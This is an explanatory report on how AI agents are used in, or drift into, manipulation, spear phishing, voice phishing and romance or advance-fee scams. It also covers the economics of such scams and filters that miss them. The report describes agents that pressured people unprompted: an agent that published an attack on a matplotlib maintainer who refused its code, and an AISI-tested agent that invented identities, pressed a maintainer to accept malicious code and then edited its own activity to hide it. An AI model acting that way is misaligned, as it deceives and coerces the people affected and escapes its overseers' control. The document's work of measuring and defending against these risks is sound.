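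The researchers tested one agent, OpenClaw running on Llama 3.2, an open-weight model that fits on a personal computer. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the replies. The agent gave harmful help in response to 38 of the 55 manipulators' requests (69%), and to 33 (60%) when it was told in general terms to be safe. It gave harmful help to only one of the 55 potential victims.

A filter designed to block harmful replies cut them to zero. This is limited evidence that the filter works, because it blocked whatever the judge rated as clearly harmful, and the same judge then marked the remaining replies. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also found no harmful replies after filtering, which is stronger evidence. But it had found harmful help in only 36% of the unfiltered replies to manipulators, compared with the first judge's 69%. Human annotators also often disagreed about what counted as harmful, so the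 69% is a rough estimate, and it describes a weak model.

Tan and colleagues also ran 20 longer exchanges with manipulators, and the agent gave harmful help in 30% of them. These exchanges used different scenarios from the single requests, so the lower figure doesn't show that longer conversations are safer. In both sets, almost all the harm came from the agent doing what a manipulative user asked. This kind of benchmark provides a good deal of evidence about how useful a model would be to a scammer, but very little about whether the model would start pressuring people without being asked.

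### Agents that wrote to strangers

The best evidence of AI pressuring people unasked comes from agents left to run on their own with an ordinary goal and a way to contact others. Several have sent strangers messages that nobody told them to send. An unwanted message becomes pressure only when the sender tries to overturn a decision the recipient has made, or plays on the recipient's guilt or fear.

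On Christmas Day 2025, the agents in AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, had the goal "Do random acts of kindness." In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct how one agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, found the email address of Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, and sent him six paragraphs of thanks. The agent's session ended three times before the email was ready, and each time it resumed where it had left off. Pike was furious. The agent had kept working until the email was sent, but it didn't press Pike any further. It sent him one message, which asked for nothing, and went looking for its next recipient.

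Agents in the same project had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, mostly to addresses the agents had made up. After the complaints at Christmas, the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. One of the project's creators said the agents were complying so far.

The emails from iLands, a platform where people set up agents that try to earn money by offering services, come closer to pressure. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Jeff Sebo, a New York University academic who writes about AI consciousness and welfare. By his rough count, he received 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Most asked for money in some way, and some explained that the agent needed it to pay for the computing that kept it running. Whatever produced it, that explanation is an appeal to sympathy when sent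 to someone who studies AI welfare. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports half a dozen such messages received in two days.

The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails to Sebo. That may be true of the individual messages, but people had given the agents the goal of earning money, and the platform let them write to strangers. The number of emails also doesn't show that any one agent wrote to him repeatedly. To the recipient, forty agents that each write once look much like one relentless sender, and Tang said the company was still working on ways to stop different agents from contacting the same person. Some agents explicitly made it easy to decline. *When the Senders Are Machines* describes an iLands email to Kgomo which said it was from an AI and added that "no is a complete answer".

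*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a message in which an AI agent lists its instructions. The agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It was told not to use its operator's identity, forge documents, or claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked. If the message is accurate, the operator set rules about honesty but none about bothering strangers.

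### Two agents that did not accept a refusal

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In early 2026 he rejected code from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to be involved in contributions. The agent then published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

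The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality included the description "scientific programming God" and instructions not to stand down if it was right and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about standing down had appeared.

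Nobody can check the operator's account. Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, with a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack and a 5% chance that a person wrote it. The 75% includes both the case where the operator wrote the combative lines in the personality file and the case where the agent added them itself. The operator says the agent ran with very little supervision. The agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else. The attack had some effect on readers, since about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent.

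The other case is better documented. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, was testing whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

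Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI had left out any instruction against deception because it didn't think models with safety training needed one. The testers had also left internet access open and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also broke the rules in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people.

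### When current models press people unprompted

The AISI case shows that a recent model can pressure a real person without being told to. Agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 test runs: 9 of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. Not all ten runs involved pressure on people, and much of the activity came from a single agent, so these figures overstate how often agents pressured people in the tests. They also can't be applied to ordinary use.

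In both cases of pressure, the agent needed approval for its code that only a particular person could give. The kindness agent needed nothing from Rob Pike and could meet its goal by writing to somebody else. This difference may be why most unprompted contact has been only a nuisance. If so, the risk is greatest where an agent has a goal it can't achieve without one person's consent, a way to contact that person, and no firm rule about accepting a refusal.

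Two cases are too few to establish the pattern, and a human may have directed the agent in the matplotlib case. Companion apps differ because the obstacle is the person trying to leave, and some products routinely pressured users as recently as 2025. Developers such as Google DeepMind now measure how often their models use manipulative tactics in conversation, as Akbulut and colleagues did, but chats with paid participants don't test what an agent does when it has just been refused.

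Instructions can help, as they seem to have done in AI Village, but only if the model follows them. Taking away an agent's email account is not a complete solution either because, as Willison points out, an agent with free use of a web browser could sign up for another one.

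## Automated spear phishing

Spear phishing used to take a lot of time because the attacker had to research each recipient before writing to them. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) did this by hand for four people, spending about 23 minutes on research and 10 minutes on writing for each. A language model can do both the research and the writing for a few cents.

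Personal details hardly helped AI change political opinions, but they may matter more in phishing, where a stranger needs a believable reason to write.

### What the studies automated

An automated campaign has five stages. Software gathers public facts about a person, for instance from a staff page. A language model condenses them into a profile and then writes an email tailored to that profile. The software sends the email and records who clicked, which can guide the next round.

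Three recent studies automated all or part of this process. Heiding and colleagues built a system for the whole process and tried it on volunteers in 2024. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to the staff of a German university (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). Francia, Hansen and colleagues used AI only to write the emails, which people then judged in a survey (*Engineered Persuasion*, 2026).

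| Stage | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues | Francia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | AI, starting from participants' sign-up answers | Software, starting from an email address | Participants supplied them |
| Building a profile | AI | AI | Participants' own answers |
| Writing | AI | AI, with a human check | AI |
| Sending | Software | A commercial training platform | No emails sent |
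| Learning from clicks | Possible, but not tested | None | None |

The last stage is the least understood. None of the three studies shows whether a system that learns from its failures writes better emails.

### A trial with 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that these would be phishing emails or that anyone would track their clicks. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups of about 25.

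| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Generic spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and sent by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The other three types of email clearly beat the spam. The tie between the AI and the experts is much less certain because the groups were small. A rate of 54% among 25 people is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%, so either could be well ahead of the other.

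The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, about a research project broad enough to interest everyone in it, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The trial doesn't compare AI with a human who researches every target. In addition, a formatting mistake turned the end of 11 of the 24 expert emails into one large link. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the other 13. That difference could be chance, but the experts' score might easily have come out differently.

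The AI's profile of the participant was accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. In 8% it described the right person but had little useful information, and in 4% it described somebody else. The researchers graded the profiles themselves, and the answers participants gave at sign-up had made them easier to identify. The share of AI emails that needed no changes rose from 25% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The paper instead compares the 25% with the 88%, which measures the quality of the profiles.

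Human help added little to the AI's results. The researchers edited the text of 48% of the emails in the group with human help, usually by changing a few words, and the increase in the click rate was equivalent to less than one extra person clicking. Among participants who explained their reaction, about 40% in the two AI groups said the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the spam group.

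### A test on a university's staff

Czybik and colleagues tested people who had not volunteered. They worked with TU Braunschweig, which regularly sends its employees fake phishing emails as training. Of its 7,741 employees, 4,010 had public information linked to their email addresses. Most of these received an email personalised by small open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware. For 100 others, a senior researcher spent five minutes on research and two minutes writing the email by hand. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and one by AI.

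| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives the first rate as 10.0%, because there it divides by the number of emails sent. The table uses delivered emails throughout.

Unusually, staff didn't consent and couldn't opt out, because the training was mandatory. The university's administration and its elected staff council approved the training, and data protection officers at both institutions approved the research. A week before the first emails, staff received training material and a warning that fake phishing was coming, and they had a debriefing at the end. The researchers read every email in advance and removed four. Anyone who clicked saw a page of advice, and the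 researchers recorded clicks anonymously so that no employee could be punished. The anonymity also meant that staff couldn't withdraw afterwards, because nobody could tell whose data to delete. Protecting their identities seems the right priority, since the university would have sent them fake phishing anyway.

Personalisation came closer to doubling the click rate than to tripling it. According to the paper's summary, it "almost triples" the rate, but that compares partly different people, because every employee without public information got a generic email. A fairer comparison uses the 600 employees with public information whom the researchers randomly assigned to generic emails. Of the 547 generic emails that reached them, 32 (5.9%) led to a click, and the difference between this rate and the rate for personalised emails is too large to be chance.

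The human-written emails did much better than the AI's, even allowing for the small sample, which is compatible with click rates from 17% to 34%. The researchers had used small models to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services, and in a brief side test ChatGPT produced better profiles. Today's models are better still, so the gap is probably a poor guide to what is possible now. Even then, the gap gave targets no economic protection, because at about 3 cents an email, an attacker could match the clicks from one handwritten message by sending two or three automated ones. Those would cost about 7 cents in total, while the handwritten message would take seven minutes to write.

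### Which personal details help

In Braunschweig, the people with the most public information were the hardest targets. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of AI-personalised emails into three groups by profile length. The click rates were 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones.

The researchers suggest that the models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing them and losing the specific facts that make an email seem personal. Their measurements of the text support this only weakly, since the emails reused about 17% of the words in long profiles and 18% in the others. Another possibility is that people with a large public presence are warier, which should also reduce their clicks on generic emails. But the click rate for the two generic emails combined was 5.5% both for people with short profiles and for people with long ones. Personalised emails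 did hardly better than this among people with long profiles. This rough comparison favours the researchers' explanation, although the generic emails received only ten clicks from each group.

Francia and colleagues tested how personal details affect people's responses to phishing emails. They asked 180 American workers for their name, workplace, job title, duties, a colleague's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o wrote each worker eight emails at four levels of detail. The first level used only the workplace, the second added the person's name and job title, the third their duties, and the fourth the colleague and the project. Participants rated how convincing each email was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

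Participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing, so their answers can't show how many would have been fooled. The differences between levels are more informative. Average ratings rose from 56.6 out of 100 at the first level to 64.3 at the fourth, and the share who said they would open the link rose from 32% to 43%. Only the fourth level was clearly better than the first at getting people to say they would open the link.

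Much of that gain may have come from mentioning the colleague. When a named sender mentioned the colleague, 47% of participants said they would open the link. The published percentages imply that the rate for the other 58 emails at the fourth level was only about 21%, lower than for emails that mentioned only the workplace. The model chose each email's supposed sender, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the relationship in an email matters more than the number of facts.

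The emails also had to fit the recipient. About a third of participants' comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One person who doesn't write lesson plans had received an email about them. Of the 62 comments on the choice of email as a channel, 58 were negative, often because a real colleague would have phoned or used the office chat. A model working from public web pages can find someone's job title more easily than it can find out how their office communicates.

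More personal detail also discouraged reporting. Among people who didn't intend to click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth, while the share who would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%. This matters to employers because reporting a phishing email can protect colleagues who received something similar.

### Why click rates differ so much

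Click rates in these and similar studies range from about 4% to well over 50%. Results differ even between studies by overlapping teams. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment led by Heiding with 112 participants, found click rates of 19% to 28% for the comparison emails, 30% to 44% for emails written by GPT-4, and 69% to 79% for emails that people had written using a set of psychological guidelines. The later trial found rates of 12% for generic emails and 54% for both the AI's emails and the experts' emails.

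Recruitment explains much of the difference between the two results. Heiding's volunteers had just told a university study about their field and agreed to receive emails based on it, so an offer of research work was close to what they expected. The Braunschweig staff had already had phishing training and had recently been told to delete anything suspicious. The 54% is therefore probably too high for strangers, and the 10% is probably too low for employees who have had no warning. Results also vary between workplaces. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025), as cited by Czybik and colleagues, found that more than 30% of recipients clicked on AI-written emails in some organisations, particularly smaller companies.

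Spam filters, which stop most real phishing, had little effect on either result. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails through ordinary filters, but when a filter blocked a generic email, they dropped it or toned down the wording. No filter blocked an AI-written one. The Braunschweig security team put the sending server on a list of trusted senders, because the aim was to test people rather than software.

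*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes another university, where about 5% of phishing attempts got past the automatic defences. If that rate applied to the AI-personalised emails in Braunschweig, a click rate of 10% of delivered emails would be 0.5% of all emails sent. But it might not apply, since these emails read like normal correspondence. When Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the Braunschweig filter, it flagged one of 3,949.

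The quality of the comparison email matters most when a paper reports that AI is several times better. In Heiding's trial, AI emails got more than four times as many clicks as old spam. In Braunschweig, they got less than twice as many as a competent generic email sent to similar people. Bethany and colleagues used a stronger comparison. They sent about 9,000 university employees emails written by either AI or communications professionals, all imitating messages from inside the university. The two kinds were about equally effective overall. The AI did as well as the professionals when the email seemed to come from a supervisor, and better when it referred to current events at the university. These emails were templates rather than personal messages, so the study is better evidence of how well AI writes than of how well it researches targets.

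Security vendors' figures can't settle how well AI-generated phishing works, since the vendors sell protection against it. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) says Hoxhunt reported a 14-fold rise in AI-generated phishing for late 2025, but figures like this measure the volume of phishing rather than its effectiveness.

### From a click to a loss

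A click shows that someone found an email believable or interesting enough to want to see more. Clicks are therefore a reasonable way to compare two emails, but a poor measure of harm. Security software often prevents a click alone from compromising a computer (*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, 2026), and the visitor usually still has to type in a password.

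Bethany and colleagues cite a study of real phishing campaigns from before the spread of language models, which found that at least 7.4% of visitors to the fake pages gave up their login details and later suffered fraudulent transactions. At that rate, 1,000 AI-personalised emails delivered in Braunschweig would have produced 104 clicks and about eight victims, compared with 59 clicks and about four victims for generic emails sent to similar people.

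This calculation assumes that people who click on a personalised email are as likely to continue as anyone else. They might be more likely to, because they already trust the sender, or less likely to, because a carefully written email sets expectations that the website then has to meet. None of these studies measured this. The number of victims also isn't the same as the number of losses, because an employer that requires a second proof of identity at login can make a stolen password useless, while at another organisation one password might let an intruder into the whole network.

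### What the cost analysis assumes

Heiding and colleagues needed a figure for this step to estimate whether automated phishing pays. Their model can be written as

$$\text{profit per email} = m\,p\,q - (w\,t + C)$$

Here *m* is the money from one victim, *p* is the click rate, and *q* is the share of clicks that lead to a payout. On the cost side, *w* is the hourly wage the scammer could earn elsewhere, *t* is the number of hours spent on each email, and *C* is the cost of sending it and running the model.

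They took *m* to be $136, from an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for *q*, so they used one from marketing, where a median of 2.35% of visits to a company's website lead to a sale. With a click rate of 54%, the expected revenue from an AI email is 136 × 0.54 × 0.0235, or about $1.72. One minute of work at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour costs 4 cents, and the model and sending cost 5 cents, which leaves about $1.63. The scammer can send 60 emails an hour, so the profit is about $98 an hour.

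The researchers repeated the calculation with the lowest and highest rates they found for any industry.

| Share of clicks that pay | Experts' profit per hour | AI's profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
| 2.35% | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| 7.9% | $9.40 | $341.90 |

At the average American wage of $34.55, the experts would lose money in every case, while the AI would lose money only at the lowest rate. The paper's main claim is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. In the table, the AI's profit is 82 times the experts' in the middle row and 36 times in the bottom row, but such ratios mean little when the experts' profit is close to zero.

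Since the experts and the AI had almost the same click rate, nearly all of the AI's advantage comes from saving time. The profit calculation assumes that the experts spend 30 minutes on each recipient, although in the trial they wrote a single email for the whole group. If those 30 minutes were spread over the 24 recipients, each would take 75 seconds, and the experts' profit in the middle row would rise from $1.20 to about $80 an hour. The researchers are right that one email wouldn't suit a large and varied group. But the advantage they calculate is over an attacker who starts again for each person, which many attackers don't do.

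The click rate is the other weak point in the estimate. If 10% of targets click, as in Braunschweig, instead of 54%, the AI profit in the middle row falls from $98 to about $14 an hour, and at American wages it becomes a loss. Building the system also costs an estimated $16,120 in programmers' time. To recover that, a scammer would need about 9,900 targets at a 54% click rate, or about 69,000 at 10%.

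The estimate also leaves out the work of turning a stolen password into money, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably makes its profit figures too high. However, the 7.4% from real campaigns is close to their most optimistic value for *q*. The analysis is therefore good evidence that AI removes most of the cost of writing to people individually, but it doesn't reliably show how much a scammer would earn.

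### Phone calls

All the email experiments sent each person only one message, so they measured personalisation and not persistence. On the phone, a caller can at least respond to doubts. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that conducts voice phishing ("vishing") calls by itself.

The researchers hired 240 people online to play the secretary of an invented company and answer three calls. Two callers had harmless requests. The third tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or her social security number, all of them made up. Participants didn't know that the callers were AI. The researchers divided them into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last.

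| Instructions to the participant | Disclosed the secret |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of what is confidential | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| The company has suffered phone scams, and staff must protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Warnings more than halved the AI's success rate but didn't reduce it to zero. The success rates are hard to apply to real offices because the secrets were fictional and the participants were hired to play helpful secretaries, which gave them good reason to cooperate. The study also had no human callers for comparison, so it shows that an AI caller can extract secrets, but not that it does so better than a person.

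Of the 116 people who didn't disclose the secret, 48 put the caller off rather than refusing outright, for instance by suggesting an email or a colleague who could help. The AI then gave up because its instructions told it not to insist too much. A more persistent system could have called back the next day, but nobody has tested how many of the 48 would then have disclosed the secret. Staying on the line longer didn't help the AI, as longer calls succeeded slightly less often.

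Each secret obtained cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on the strength of the warning. The voice is unlikely to reveal that such a caller is an AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners could not reliably tell AI-generated scam calls from human recordings. They took hesitations and breathing sounds as signs of a person, and often mistook real people whose speech was flat and flawless for machines.

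## What scams in volume cost, and what holds them back

A phishing email or an automated phone call costs so little that one success can pay for many failures. A romance-baiting scam takes weeks of conversation with each person, so its profitability depends much more on the cost of conversation.

### When a conversation pays

On average, a conversation makes money for the scammer if

$$p\,S > C$$

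The scammer breaks even when *p* = *C*/*S*, where *p* is the chance that the person pays, *S* is the sum the scammer takes, and *C* is the cost of the conversation.

Suppose a scammer takes $2,000 from each victim. If each conversation costs him $100, he needs 5% of people to pay to break even. If it costs $10, he needs only 0.5%. If 1% pay, he loses an average of $80 per conversation at the higher cost and makes $10 at the lower one.

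Real losses are often larger. The journalists' consortium ICIJ (2026) cites Federal Trade Commission data showing more than 70,000 reports of romance scams in the United States in 2025 and losses of $1.47 billion, or about $21,000 per report. At that average, a scammer could spend as much as $100 on each conversation and still break even if one person in 210 paid. But the typical loss may be smaller, because a few enormous losses can greatly raise an average and people who lost little may not have reported it.

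Besides the conversations, a scammer has to pay for accounts to write from and a way to collect the money. AI does not necessarily make either cheaper.

### Why expensive conversations protect doubters

Many fraudulent emails tell stories about West African fortunes that most readers find absurd. Herley (2012) argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that this absurdity helps the scammer. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long exchange that takes up the scammer's time. A believable email would draw replies from many people who would become suspicious before paying. An absurd story puts them off at the start, and most of those who still reply are promising targets.

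Herley treats this as a classification problem. The scammer doesn't know who would pay, so he guesses from clues, such as whether a person answered a ridiculous email. He loses the cost of the conversation if he pursues someone who never pays, and he loses income if he drops someone who would have paid. The more a conversation costs, the surer he has to be that the person will pay before he starts one.

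Cost can have a large effect. Suppose 500 people out of 100,000 would pay a scammer $2,000. Suppose also, as in one of Herley's examples, that when the scammer compares someone who would pay with someone who wouldn't, he uses his clues to pick the right one 90% of the time. Herley's formulas then give the most profitable number of people to pursue.

| | At $100 per conversation | At $10 per conversation |
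|---|---|---|
| People pursued | 1,550 | 18,560 |
| Victims who pay | 174 | 409 |
| Spent on conversations | $155,000 | $186,000 |
| Profit | $193,000 | $632,000 |

When the cost falls by 90%, the scammer pursues 12 times as many people and finds more than twice as many victims. The 235 new victims would have paid before, but they seemed too unlikely to pay to justify spending $100 on them. He also spends slightly more on conversation in total, because it has become a better investment.

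When conversations are cheap, a scammer also has less need for an absurd opening to screen out sceptics. At $100 per conversation, he would lose $9 million by talking to all 100,000 people, while at $10 he would break even. He could therefore use a believable first message, even though it would draw in sceptics too.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Newcomers with few resources might use the Nigerian story because it is cheap and has worked before, and most of them might fail. This is a fair objection to Herley's explanation of the emails, but the link between cost and screening has better support, because insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues described dropping people who kept expressing doubts.

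### The price of an AI romance scam

In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) set out to measure what a romance scam costs when an AI agent runs it. They built a synthetic online environment that linked a dating service, a social network and webmail, with invented people for the agent to contact. They counted the scam as complete if the agent sent an email asking for a bank transfer and giving payment details.

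The researchers gave 19 models ten attempts each. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), all 21 successful attempts came from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The closed frontier models generally stopped earlier, and Francis and colleagues conclude that these models' safety features are robust against this kind of scam. Very small models failed because they weren't capable enough. Some mid-sized open-weight models were capable enough and didn't refuse, and the researchers estimate that using them would cost over 90% less per scam than human labour in a scam centre.

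A successful run cost about 20 cents in model charges, not counting the failed runs. EconoTimes also reports an average of about 30 cents per run. If that average covers all 190 runs, they cost $57 altogether, or $2.70 for each success. A scammer would spend less by using only the models that work.

The invented people were programmed to comply, so the experiment shows what an agent's work costs but not how many real people would pay. At 20 cents a conversation and $2,000 a victim, the scammer would need only one person in 10,000 to pay to break even. But a real romance scam goes on for weeks, and the target hesitates, disappears and asks questions. If that took 100 times as much computation, each conversation would cost $20 and the scammer would need one person in 100 to pay. The researchers suggest testing longer conversations and less compliant targets.

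Short scams avoid most of this uncertainty about cost. In the furniture scam that Squire simulated, the buyer usually paid by the third exchange, and all 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, with AI playing both sides. The delivery fee was $70, so a seller with no other expenses would break even if about one buyer in 4,700 paid.

### Why coerced workers could still be cheaper

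Scam insiders, however, told Gressel and colleagues between late 2024 and 2025 that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying for API access to a commercial model.

The insiders compared workers with the commercial AI services of 2024 and 2025, while the saving of more than 90% comes from open-weight models in late 2026. Insiders also described strict orders to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, which would have ruled out several of the open-weight models that did well in Squire's simulation.

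Comparing a worker's upkeep with a software bill may also leave out other costs and risks. The syndicate has to recruit, house and control its workforce and secure protection from local authorities, and a police raid can shut down the whole site. If these are left out, a worker held in debt may look very cheap, because compounds recover part of what they spend on workers by charging them inflated prices for basic amenities, and billed one worker for "breathing seaside air".

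Syndicates can use coerced workers and AI together. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. On a typical shift, he used software built with American AI models to chat with more than 100 people at once. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a month.

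In an invented example, a compound spends $30 a day on a worker who keeps 30 conversations going, so each conversation costs $1 a day. If AI lets the worker keep 100 going, the cost of each falls to 30 cents a day, plus the cost of the software. A six-week conversation would then cost about $13 in labour instead of $42. Much of the saving from AI can therefore come before any compound replaces its workers, which gives the syndicate a reason to keep them.

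### Which scams models refuse

*Cheap Date?* suggests that a criminal can't simply ask a leading commercial model to run a romance scam from start to finish. Squire's results, published a month earlier, are much less reassuring. She had ten current models play the furniture seller, who wants the delivery fee in advance, and her instructions never mentioned a scam. Each model had 120 conversations with simulated buyers.

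| Model playing the seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 104 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 10 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 12 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 |
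| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

In the remaining conversations, the buyer walked away or the two sides reached no agreement. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). The share was 76% for the six open-weight models and 40% for the four closed ones, though the closed models varied widely. Grok refused every time. Opus rarely refused but usually dropped the demand for advance payment, often saying it would play an honest seller instead.

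These percentages are mainly evidence of what the simulated sellers would do. They don't predict how many people would fall for the scam, because the same model played both roles and the simulated buyers had instructions to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery.

In 472 conversations, the seller model's reasoning or messages treated the situation as a possible scam, but in 133 of those it still took the money. Squire found that the models tended to reason about their own honesty instead of the buyer's risk. Sonnet, for example, reasoned that it intended to deliver the furniture, though it had no means of doing so.

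The buyer's caution mattered more. Three of the four types of buyer paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The fourth, who wanted proof that the seller was a person who could be found, paid in 21%. Some models answered this buyer's doubts by inventing a name or phone number. Kimi gave this buyer a phone number in 16 conversations and got paid in all 16. The simulated buyers couldn't call the number, though a real buyer could.

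Safeguards looked even weaker in the early 2025 scam trial, in which the AI kept up a false identity for a week. Real progress probably explains part of the difference between that trial and *Cheap Date?*.

But progress can't explain why current models from the same companies ran the furniture scam. The tasks also differed in how much of the harm was visible to the model. The agent in the week-long trial had to befriend someone and recommend a harmless app, so there was no theft in its conversations to refuse. In *Cheap Date?*, one agent had to carry out the whole scam, from the dating profile to the request for a transfer. The furniture scam falls between the two, because asking for money in advance is suspicious, but honest sellers sometimes do it too. Models seem to refuse reliably when the task is recognizably a familiar crime, but unreliably when their part in the crime resembles ordinary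 life.

*Cheap Date?* also tested every model with the same plain set-up and did not try to get around the safeguards. It is therefore good evidence of how well safeguards work against casual misuse, but weaker evidence of how well they work against a determined criminal, who could also switch to an open-weight model. As long as capable open-weight models will run the scam, refusals by the best closed models limit the quality of the AI that scammers can use but can't stop them from using AI.

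### Why filters miss friendly messages

Many companies add a filter, a separate program that checks text for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three such filters (Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service), which detected 0.0% of them.

Safeguards like these mostly look for explicit harms such as hate speech, harassment and encouragement of self-harm. A scammer who asks "How did your interview go?" sends exactly what a friend would send, so no analysis of that message alone could tell them apart. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, point out that a request for money or secrecy is often suspicious because of where it comes in a conversation, whatever its wording.

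Several weak signs of a scam can together be strong evidence. Suppose that one online acquaintance in 1,000 is a scammer, and that there are four signs: the person first wrote apparently by mistake, avoids meeting, wants to move to another app, and talks about investments. Suppose also that each sign appears in 60% of scammers and 10% of honest acquaintances, independently of the others. Any one sign then raises the chance of a scam from 0.1% to only 0.6%, but all four together raise it to 56%.

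A detector therefore has to keep track of the conversation. The system that Adnan and colleagues built keeps a running summary and reviews it every five messages, or every two once the threat seems high. It identified all 83 scams in a public collection of romance frauds. It was also right 97.8% of the time on a mixed set of 278 conversations, some of them simulated by AI, covering eight kinds of scam. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) reports that 927 of 1,026 examples were classified correctly, but only 15 of the 1,026 were labelled "romance scam" (14 of them classified correctly).

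Such accuracy is less impressive when most conversations are honest. If one conversation in 1,000 were a scam, and a detector correctly classified 98% of scams and 98% of honest conversations, about 95% of its alarms would be false. Such alarms might be tolerable as private warnings, but they would be a poor basis for closing people's accounts.

The detector also needs access to the conversation. A model's developer can check what passes through its own service, but not what an open-weight model writes on a scammer's computer. Anyone else has to detect the scam from the platform, the bank or the victim's phone.

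### Accounts and identity checks

Dating and social media platforms can require proof of identity before letting anyone write to strangers. Scam workers get around this by buying identities, which Gressel and colleagues found often cost $70 to $100 per profile. That is the same as the model fees for 350 to 500 successful runs in *Cheap Date?*.

The amount a fake profile adds to the cost of each conversation depends on how long the profile survives. If a $100 profile starts 100 conversations before the platform closes it, it adds $1 to each. If the platform closes it after five, it adds $20, and a scammer who takes $2,000 from each victim needs 1% of people to pay just to cover the profile. Once the conversations themselves are nearly free, finding fake profiles quickly may raise a scammer's costs more than any measure that makes AI more expensive.

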